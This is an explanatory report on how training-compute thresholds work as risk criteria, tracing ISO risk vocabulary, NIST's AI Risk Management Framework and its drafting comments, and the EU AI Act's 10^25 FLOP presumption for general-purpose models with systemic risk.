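# Compute thresholds as risk criteria in AI risk management frameworks

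## What are risk criteria and training compute?

A compute threshold applies a rule, duty or procedure to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets one for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. Once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre).

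Most risk management frameworks contain no compute threshold. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, gives organisations a procedure for finding and handling risks but lets them decide how much risk to accept. Whether the number of operations used to train a model could play a part in that decision depends on what risk managers mean by a criterion and what that number measures.

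### Risk criteria and the risk management cycle

The shared vocabulary of risk management comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its general guidelines, ISO 31000, define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, defines risk criteria as "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated". In the United States, NIST's glossary entry *risk criteria* uses almost the same wording, taken from an older ISO guide.

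According to the notes to the ISO definition, an organisation bases its risk criteria on its objectives and circumstances, and can derive them from standards, laws and policies. A company can therefore adopt a number in a statute, such as a compute threshold, as a risk criterion, but it still has to decide what to use the number for.

Under ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), an organisation sets its criteria at the start of an assessment by deciding how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to combine several risks, and how much risk it may take in pursuit of its aims. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting criteria early prevents AI developers from loosening them just before a release. ISO also wants organisations to keep their criteria under review and amend them where necessary. This is slightly at odds with fixing criteria in advance, but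 a review that changes a limit for every future case is different from a manager moving the limit once the results are in.

Workplace noise rules are a familiar example of risk criteria. In Great Britain, the Control of Noise at Work Regulations 2005 base employers' duties on a worker's average daily or weekly exposure, measured in decibels weighted to the sensitivity of the human ear, or dB(A). *Regulations*, a page by the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, lists three levels. At 80 dB(A), the employer must assess the risk and give workers information and training. At 85 dB(A), the employer must provide hearing protection. No worker's exposure may exceed 87 dB(A), after allowing for any hearing protection worn.

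The owner of a joinery with a planing machine begins by setting the scope, context and criteria. The scope and context are the shop floor and its workers, and the criteria are the noise levels in the regulations, since Parliament and the ministry have already made most of the choices. The owner then identifies the risks: the planer and the extraction fan are the sources, and they could cause hearing loss and permanent ringing in the ears. In the analysis, the owner estimates the size of the risk by measuring the workers' exposure and checking whether the existing controls reduce it. Suppose the planer operator's exposure averages 88 dB(A) and that of the worker at the assembly bench averages 82 dB(A).

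Evaluation compares those results with the criteria. The bench worker's noise exposure is above 80, so they need information and training. The operator's is above 85, so they must have ear defenders. Whether the operator is also over the limit of 87 depends on how much noise the ear defenders take off the 88. The next step is treatment, which might mean a quieter cutter, shorter turns at the machine or better ear defenders. The owner then measures again, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it further if it is not. ISO uses the term "risk tolerance" for a readiness to bear that remaining risk in pursuit of one's objectives. Monitoring continues throughout, because machines wear and people change jobs. Although the steps are presented in sequence, ISO describes the process as iterative in practice.

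### Trigger, rating factor and acceptance criterion

The numbers in the noise regulations do different jobs, and a compute threshold could in principle do any of them.

A trigger starts further scrutiny without deciding its outcome. For example, an employer whose staff are exposed to 81 dB(A) has passed the 80 dB(A) level and must carry out an assessment, whatever it then finds. A trigger can be crude because flagging a safe workplace leads only to one unnecessary assessment, though missing dangerous workplaces is more serious.

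An acceptance criterion, such as the limit of 87 dB(A), determines whether an activity may go ahead. HSE's *Employers' responsibilities* distinguishes "action values", which call for specific steps, from "exposure limit values", which employers must not exceed. Other industries often state such limits as probabilities of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

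The noise limit is a physical quantity used in place of a probability. IEC (2019), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment techniques, allows an organisation to define acceptable risk through "a parameter related to risk", together with a limit beyond which the risk becomes unacceptable. An acceptance criterion measured in arithmetic operations would therefore be allowed in form. But a noise limit is worth having because sound damages hearing by a known mechanism. Anyone who proposes a limit on training compute has to show a comparably firm connection between compute and harm.

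A rating factor is an input that raises or lowers the assessed level of a risk, but does not decide it without other inputs. An exposure of 94 dB(A) is worse than one of 86, so the owner of the joinery would probably deal with it first, but would also consider how many people stand near the machine and how reliably they wear their ear defenders. IEC separates criteria for judging the significance of a risk from criteria for accepting it, and notes that significance seldom depends on magnitude alone. It also warns against doing arithmetic with ranking scales. If a company scored its models from 1 to 5 for both compute and number of users, multiplying the scores would not produce a real measurement, although the result would look like one.

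Real schemes do not always fit this vocabulary. At 85 dB(A), the employer must treat the risk, which is more than further study but less than a ban. The AI Act's threshold is similarly mixed, since it triggers both cybersecurity and evaluation duties.

For AI, the clearest separation of roles is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its signatories run light, often automated, tests on a model at "trigger points" throughout its life, which they may define by training compute or by other measures such as elapsed time or stage of development. To decide whether the risks are acceptable, they use risk tiers defined by what a model can do, optionally adding other suitable metrics, and they proceed with development, sale or use only if the risks are judged acceptable. Koessler and colleagues likewise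 treat limits on capability and on estimated risk as acceptance criteria, and a compute threshold only as an initial filter.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers also use "compute" to mean the chips in a data centre or the speed of those chips. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy FLOP per second is the car's speed. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, one chip would need about 317 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and ten thousand chips would need less than twelve days,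 but a threshold in FLOP treats both runs the same because their totals are equal.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction, such as the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Each round requires computing operations, and their total number rises with the number of weights and the amount of data. A bigger training run usually means a bigger network, more data, or both.

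A model's loss is the error in its predictions. Loss falls fairly regularly as networks, datasets and training compute grow, and researchers call these relationships scaling laws. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart by the research group Epoch AI, covering 231 language models, in which larger training runs reach lower loss. Models with lower loss have also tended to do better at practical tasks such as examinations and programming, but this relationship is less regular, and a developer cannot tell from the loss which abilities a model will have. Developers nevertheless invest heavily in scale. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

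Training happens in stages. In pre-training, developers train the network on an enormous and varied set of text, images or audio, which gives it general knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Human raters may judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, software may check the answers automatically. Developers group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as post-training.

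Inference is the use of a model after training. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can, over time, use far more computation than training did. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because a model in reinforcement learning has to generate many attempts for scoring, which is the same kind of computation as inference.

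For years, nearly all training compute went into pre-training. Erben and her co-authors make an educated guess that one round of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% of the roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used in its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems in explicit steps, they report a post-training share of around 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider shift since January 2025, with capability gains coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Training compute can include post-training if the counting rules do, but it excludes the computation used when someone runs the model.

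### Compute as a proxy and compute as a cause

One reason a framework might use training compute is that it is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which have some bearing on how much damage misuse or malfunction could cause. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can quantify it, measure it early in a model's life and have outsiders verify it. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and advises against using it alone.

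The other reason is that chips draw electricity for each operation they perform. If an organisation counts energy use or emissions among its concerns, compute is therefore a direct cause of risk, or a "risk source" in ISO's vocabulary. If a data centre performed 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per joule, a figure chosen only for illustration, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would use 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, or about 5.6 gigawatt-hours. The harm from that electricity depends on how the grid generates it.

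Which operations to count depends on whether a compute threshold is meant to track capability or energy use. A proxy for capability can reasonably leave out failed experiments, which added nothing to the finished model, but a measure of energy use has to include them, along with every answer the model later gives to a user. Better training algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed FLOP figure becomes a weaker sign of capability, while each operation still uses the same energy. More efficient chips reduce the energy used per operation without changing how many operations a given capability requires. A threshold chosen for one purpose is therefore unlikely to suit the other.

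### What force a threshold has

How binding a threshold is also depends on the document that contains it. An organisation may follow a voluntary framework such as NIST's in whole, in part or not at all. A technical standard records what a standards body has agreed, as guidance or as requirements, and is usually binding only where a contract or a law makes it so. Following a standard is not a legal defence by itself, and the British edition of ISO 31000 carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". A code of practice can be more closely tied to the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU code as a voluntary tool for meeting the duties in the AI Act, although the code's own terms say that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A law binds everyone within its scope, as the noise regulations bind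 the joiner. The 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold in the AI Act therefore creates duties even for companies that never agreed to it, whereas the same figure in NIST's framework would be one for organisations to consider.

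## What does the NIST framework say about compute, and what became of a proposal to add it?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contains no compute threshold. It covers computing resources mainly because they consume energy and affect the environment. While NIST was drafting the text in 2022, an independent researcher asked it to recommend training compute as one measure of a model's risk of misuse. The final version doesn't contain that recommendation, and NIST's public list of the comments doesn't include a reason.

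### How the framework handles risk

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its main part, the Core, groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions. GOVERN covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. MAP covers working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. MEASURE covers testing the system and tracking its risks. MANAGE covers deciding which risks to treat first, how to treat them and whether the project should go ahead. Each outcome has a number, so MAP 1.5 is the fifth outcome in the first category of MAP.

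The NIST framework defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on context and use. Organisations should follow any risk criteria and tolerances that their regulators, sector or profession have established, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves if none exist. Under MAP 1.5, they should determine and document their risk tolerance.

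Two other outcomes rely on that risk tolerance. Under GOVERN 1.3, organisations use it to decide how much risk management a system needs. Under MEASURE 2.6, they show before deployment that the remaining risk does not exceed it. Organisations can therefore use a trigger under GOVERN 1.3 and an acceptance criterion under MEASURE 2.6, but they have to define both themselves.

For example, a hospital and a toy shop might use the same language model in their chat services. The hospital could tolerate almost no wrong answers about doses, while the shop could tolerate a fair number about delivery times, even though the model's training compute is the same.

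NIST comes closest to a general limit in its passage on unacceptable risk, which gives three examples: serious harm is about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or there is a risk of catastrophe. In such cases, organisations should stop developing and deploying the system "in a safe manner" until they have the risks under sufficient control. This is a qualitative acceptance criterion. An organisation can observe severe harm as it happens, but it has to judge whether a catastrophic risk is present before any harm occurs, and the framework gives no way to measure that risk.

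NIST also suggests giving higher initial priority to systems trained on sensitive data, such as personal information, and to those whose outputs affect people. Systems that interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data may start with lower priority. Size is not among these criteria, so even a very large model could start with low priority if it was trained on readings from the physical environment and interacted only with other computer systems. NIST adds that organisations should keep reassessing low-priority systems, because they can still have downstream safety or social effects.

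### Where computing appears in the text

Three passages in the framework concern the environmental impact of computing. NIST lists the energy and environmental implications of "resource-heavy computing demands" among the risks that AI shares with other software. An appendix on how AI differs from traditional software lists the computation needed to develop AI systems and its impact on the environment. Under MEASURE 2.12, organisations assess and document the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models.

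MEASURE 2.12 prescribes no unit and sets no limit. A developer could report electricity in kilowatt-hours, emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide or water in litres. It might estimate the electricity from a count of operations, but it could also read the meter at the data centre.

In the same appendix, NIST lists the "scale and complexity" of systems among the risks that are new or greater in AI, noting that many systems contain billions or even trillions of "decision points". It also lists the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail. NIST does not define a decision point, though given the numbers, it probably means a model's weights. The framework therefore treats size as a source of risk, but it sets no threshold for size and does not include the amount of computation used in training.

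NIST warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, lose important nuance, or end up measuring something unrelated to the harm. Anyone proposing a compute threshold would have to answer those warnings, but they apply equally to test scores and user counts. The framework does not prevent a developer from using GOVERN 1.3 to require outside testing of every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

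### The drafting, from 2021 to 2023

NIST began the framework with a request for information in the summer of 2021. Englander and Wang (2021), replying with two colleagues, called quantifying risk the greatest challenge in one of their entries. They wrote that some risks can't be measured because the events are rare, data are missing or nobody yet knows that the risk exists. They considered it even harder to decide what level of risk is acceptable, which usually depends on the application. They suggested that NIST model the framework's structure on the Basel Accords for banks and the EU's Solvency II directive for insurers. They also complained that governments were giving very little serious discussion to globally catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

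The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, made a similar point. Brown, its government affairs adviser, asked NIST to emphasise the combined risk from effects that are individually unlikely but have severe consequences. NIST's December 2021 concept paper mentioned such effects, and Aguirre, Brown and colleagues welcomed this in *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022).

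The first full draft, NIST's *Initial Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), followed in March 2022. NIST held a workshop on it at the end of that month and asked for comments by 29 April. The Future of Life Institute again raised catastrophic and unacceptable risks, and added the management of general-purpose systems. Eth, commenting as an individual, objected to estimating harm from past uses of similar technology. A short record will probably contain no example of a severe but very unlikely accident, so an estimate based on that record will be too low. He suggested other methods, such as working out a minimum probability for the severe outcome.

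The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) appeared on 18 August 2022 with a draft Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for reaching the framework's outcomes. NIST (2022) invited comments until 29 September and scheduled a third workshop for October. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76 respondents, including Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, the American Civil Liberties Union and several individuals.

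### The proposal to measure risk by training compute

One of those individuals, an independent researcher, wrote to NIST on 28 September 2022, the day before the deadline. The researcher recommended using compute as a measure of an AI model's risk and promoting data cards, which are standardised summaries of essential facts about a dataset.

The argument about compute started from page 20 of the draft, where NIST referred to third-party data or AI systems "deemed to be high-risk" without defining the term. The researcher found this unsurprising, because the term is extremely difficult to define. The researcher proposed approaching the problem through capability, since more capable models are one cause of greater risk. Larger models, for instance, produce more believable content, which people can use in new ways to spread disinformation or harass others. The letter supported this with passages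 from a 2021 report on foundation models by Bommasani and colleagues, including one about an Indian investigative journalist who left public life for months after someone put her face on a pornographic video.

The researcher then argued that capabilities are easier to quantify than "riskiness", which is subjective. As evidence, the letter cited an analysis in which OpenAI wrote that algorithmic innovation and data are difficult to track but compute is "unusually quantifiable", and that growth in compute had been a key component of AI progress. A chart from the same analysis showed the compute used in prominent systems rising over time. The researcher concluded that the framework should recommend training compute as one measure of a model's risk of misuse.

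The request was modest. The letter did not propose a specific number of operations, a duty triggered at a certain level, or a ban. It described compute as one of several factors for rating risk, and the researcher limited it to the risk of misuse. The reasoning has a gap, because OpenAI's remark was about how easily compute can be counted, not how easily capability can be measured. Whether compute is a good enough proxy for capability to support the conclusion is a separate question.

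The recommendation also only loosely fits the passage that prompted it. The words "high-risk" appeared in GOVERN 6.2, which covers contingency plans for failures or incidents in outside suppliers' data and systems. A company that buys a recruitment tool needs such a plan if the tool could stop working or begin rejecting suitable candidates, but these problems are different from misuse by propagandists. The company would also have to get the compute figure from its supplier, who might not want to disclose it.

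Second, the researcher argued in the letter that NIST should explicitly recommend data cards in the framework itself. The researcher noted that the US military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had adopted them, and that the draft Playbook referred to them only indirectly, in two places.

### What other commenters asked for

Five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to NIST on the same day. They were also concerned about powerful models, but their *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) focused on the consequences such models might have. They urged NIST to keep its statement that development should stop where catastrophic risks are present. They argued that NIST had a precedent for asking about such risks, because its guide to information security assessments already contained criteria for rating an impact as catastrophic.

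They also listed features that could make an AI system dangerous to society as a whole:

- It could fail in the same way across several critical services at once.
- It could spread the same bias through a large part of the population.
- It could lend itself to many harmful uses that its developers never intended.
- It could help to improve the algorithms of advanced AI systems, including its own.
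- It could pursue a badly specified goal, such as a short-term measure of success.

In a footnote to the letter, UC Berkeley divided AI systems into a few large, cutting-edge models with many purposes, narrower applications built on top of them, and the many small systems that do one job. It saw substantial potential for effects on society in the first group, which included OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The grouping depends partly on scale but has no numerical boundary. Readers in 2022 could recognise the few models in the first group, but a company training a new model would have had more trouble telling whether it belonged there. A compute figure could have helped the company decide.

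The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, suggested that the Playbook's website ask visitors a few questions, such as how large their organisation was, how many parameters (adjustable weights) their model had and how much compute they were using. The site would then direct them to the most relevant practices. Compute would have helped to sort users, but not to rate the risk of their models. The Federation added that the site should present the result as an example, not a definitive answer.

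The Federation wanted guidance for developers who lack data on how likely different impacts are. It said they should aim to put an upper bound on the possible harm, for instance by limiting the scale of a system's influence until they can guarantee a low enough risk. It also asked NIST to explain how an organisation should make a "go/no-go" decision when catastrophic risks might be present. Of the three submissions, only the independent researcher's proposed training compute as a measure of risk.

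Avanade, a technology consultancy, raised an objection in its notes on NIST's draft that bears on the environmental passages. Its reviewer classed the possibility that an autonomous vehicle might hit an animal as a risk, but the large amount of energy needed to train an AI system as a known cost. If one accepts that distinction, training compute fits oddly in the framework, because it appears mostly in connection with a nearly certain effect rather than the uncertain harms that risk management usually deals with.

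### What changed in the final text

NIST published the finished framework in January 2023. The passages that matter for compute changed as follows.

| Subject | Second draft, August 2022 | Final text, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Organisations define their own where no law, regulation or norm sets one | The same approach, with an added instruction to follow existing guidelines for "risk criteria" |
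| Stopping a project | Development and deployment should cease in "some cases" of "the highest risk" | They should cease where negative risk levels are "unacceptable" |
| GOVERN 1.3 | Organisations measure all risks that they find significant | Organisations match their risk management effort to their risk tolerance |
| MAP 1.5 | Organisations determine their risk tolerances | Organisations determine and document them |
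| GOVERN 6.2 | Refers to "high-risk" third-party data or systems without defining the term | No change |
| Environmental impact of training | MEASURE 2.10 | MEASURE 2.12, with almost the same wording |
| Risks shared with other software | Privacy and security | Adds the energy and environmental effects of heavy computing |

The change from "the highest risk" to "unacceptable" in the passage on stopping a project is significant. Some system in any set will carry the highest risk, even if all of them are harmless, whereas the new wording implies a limit, although NIST did not say where it lies. The added instruction on existing guidelines gives organisations a reason to use a compute threshold that a regulator or professional body has already set.

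The final text includes neither of the independent researcher's recommendations. GOVERN 6.2 still does not define "high-risk," the text does not mention data cards, and the only new reference to computing is about energy and the environment.

NIST does seem to have used other comments from the same round. UC Berkeley researchers suggested that safety testing cover a product "to be deployed" instead of one already deployed, asked for the security section to mention "abuse" and "misuse", and offered new wording for a sentence on tracking emergent risks. All three changes are in the final version, but other commenters may have proposed them too, so the Berkeley letter may not have been the cause.

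There is no comparable record for the compute proposal. NIST's page lists the submitters but includes no replies to them, and the framework contains only a general statement that public comments informed its development. This is too little evidence to call the omission a reasoned rejection, since NIST's staff may never have discussed the idea at length.

NIST's principles for the framework do not fully explain why it left compute out. NIST wanted a text that was "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and that would apply to any AI technology, and a fixed compute limit would have fit poorly with both aims. But the researcher had not asked for a limit. NIST could have listed compute as an optional measure without prescribing anything, as it did with sensitive data and contact with people in its guidance on setting priorities.

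### Compute in the companion documents

NIST expected to supplement the framework with profiles, which apply its functions to a particular sector or technology. The best known is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST wrote it under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to the introduction reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST's project web page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), presents the profile as a set of proposed actions that organisations choose from based on their own goals and priorities.

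The profile treats compute as an environmental issue. One of its twelve risks is environmental impacts from the heavy use of computing in training and running generative models. For MEASURE 2.12, it suggests estimating the energy and water consumed in training, fine-tuning and deployment, and comparing the resources used in training with those used at inference. It also suggests factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, such as the possibility of malicious use and harm to public safety, but training compute is not one of them.

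NIST addressed misuse, the independent researcher's main concern, in a separate document, NIST AI 800-1, which its US AI Safety Institute issued as a draft in July 2024 and again in January 2025. *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (Titus and Langevin, 2024) is the Federation of American Scientists' response to the first version. The drafts cover "dual-use foundation models", a term from Executive Order 14110 for broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The order's definition includes having at least tens of billions of parameters and dangerous capabilities. Its compute figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was part of a separate reporting requirement for companies. By 2024, the US government had therefore used training compute to select models for scrutiny, but in an executive order rather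 than in NIST's framework.

NIST's work under the order drew a new round of requests. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, focused their comments on dual-use foundation models. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Response to Request for Information*, asked NIST to consider minimum criteria for unacceptable risks, which the framework does not set. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The framework does not depend on the order, because it was published nine months before Biden signed the order.

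The Berkeley researchers developed their ideas into their own profile for general-purpose models, first published in 2023 and updated in 2025. It follows the framework's functions and numbering but is not a NIST document. Under MAP 1.5, where NIST asks for a documented risk tolerance, the profile recommends that developers set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks, starting from NIST's three examples. These thresholds concern harm, so a developer would still need a way to decide which models to assess against them.

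### The revision under way in 2026

NIST planned to review the framework, with formal public input, by 2028 at the latest. The Federation of American Scientists had asked for an update at least once a year. For political reasons, the White House called for a revision sooner. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

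In August 2026, the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The passage on risk tolerance was still on NIST's site, including the statement that the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. On 10 November, Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0* on a personal website, compared the framework with another set of AI controls and still used the 2023 version. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that version 1.0 was still current at the start of December.

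In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, describes as guidance for energy, water and transport operators, not an update of the framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports on an August draft from NIST that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own AI evaluations.

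The Action Plan's instruction could affect the little that the framework contains about computing. The 2023 text never uses the words "climate change", so if NIST reads the instruction narrowly, it would leave MEASURE 2.12 and the passages on energy unchanged. If NIST reads it broadly and also removes material on environmental impact, it would delete nearly every reference to computing resources. The closest remaining statement about compute would then be the appendix's remark about the scale of AI systems.

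## What does the EU AI Act require about compute?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and for general-purpose AI models. Compute plays no part in deciding which systems count as having sensitive uses. For general-purpose models, the amount of compute used in training largely decides which providers have the heaviest duties. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 but left the training-compute threshold for those duties at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

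### High-risk systems

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used in areas that the Act lists, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether its maker trained it on a laptop or built it on a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The compute used to train that model would not by itself make the model high-risk.

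Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and reduce them until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to its purpose. The maker of a recruitment tool might decide before testing that the tool may reject at most 3% of qualified applicants, and that the rates for men and women may differ by at most one percentage point. These limits would be acceptance criteria, and under the Act the provider sets the figures. Training compute could not serve as such a criterion, because it doesn't measure how often the tool rejects qualified applicants.

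Annex IV, which lists the contents of a high-risk system's technical documentation, requires the provider to record the computational resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system. It sets no limit on those resources.

These rules do not apply yet. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

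### Which models count as general-purpose

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act's definition of these models requires "significant generality" but gives no test for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, provide one. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

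The Commission considered it unfeasible to list every task a general model should be able to do. It chose compute instead because it combines network size and the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough, and training such a model takes roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier examples had included models that universities and non-profits trained purely for research, which it decided were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

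The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allow exceptions both ways. For example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A chess model trained with the same compute does not even meet the criteria, since it generates neither language nor images. Conversely, an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would still be general-purpose.

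The 10<sup>23</sup> figure has less legal force than the Act's own threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> because it comes from guidelines that do not bind providers. The Commission bases its enforcement on those guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Models with systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

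The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects this bar to move as models improve. Because the definition compares models with one another and doesn't measure harm, a model could stop meeting it when newer models surpass it, even if it is as dangerous as before.

Article 51 calls for technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (standard tests of ability), to determine whether a model has such capabilities. The Commission had not yet specified those tools when the guidelines came out. Without using them, a model can be presumed to have such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a figure the Commission can amend through a delegated act.

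The notification duty can miss capable models trained with less compute than the threshold. If a developer with very efficient methods matched the leading models using 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, its model would have high-impact capabilities. It would therefore count as a model with systemic risk, and the developer would have all the duties that follow. But on the Commission's reading, developers only have to notify it when they meet the compute threshold, or a related one for companies that modify someone else's model, so it would have to learn about this model some other way.

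Designation is meant for models that the presumption misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII gives it seven criteria to take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
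- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

Compute is one factor in this list and has no fixed weight. A model trained with well below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could qualify through its wide reach and test results. The provider of a designated model takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Act does not offer this reassessment to a provider whose model was presumed to qualify because of its compute. That provider has to argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission.

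### The duties that follow

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
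- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development
- recording serious incidents and reporting them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protecting the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

Open-source developers, who are otherwise exempt from the first two general duties, lose that exemption when their model has systemic risk.

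The 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold does not limit what a company may train or sell. Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a provider must withhold a model. The Code of Practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, calls for signatories to define such levels.

### A planned run of 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Suppose a company in Toronto plans to train a language model with 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and sell access to it in the EU. The Commission expects the company to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins, because developers allocate their chips in advance. If the company settles on the plan on 4 January, it knows that day that the model will pass the threshold. Article 52 then requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and by 18 January at the latest.

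The company cannot wait until the count passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to notify, which would happen after 50 days in a 90-day run at a steady speed. In its notification, it must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached that number. If the company had planned for 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it would not have to notify anyone yet, but it should keep checking the total because later fine-tuning could push the model past the threshold.

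The start date of the Article 55 duties is less clear. Under the guidelines, the duties begin when the model meets the condition in Article 51, which would be day 50 based on the compute count alone. But the guidelines also describe risk assessment as continuous throughout a model's life, which they count from the start of pre-training, so a careful company would start its risk assessment on the first day.

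With its notification, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof, and the Commission asks for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The more promising argument is that the model will not have high-impact capabilities. Since the model does not yet exist in January, the company would have to forecast its benchmark scores, for instance by extrapolating from smaller training runs, and compare them with those of the leading models. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and the tools it will use.

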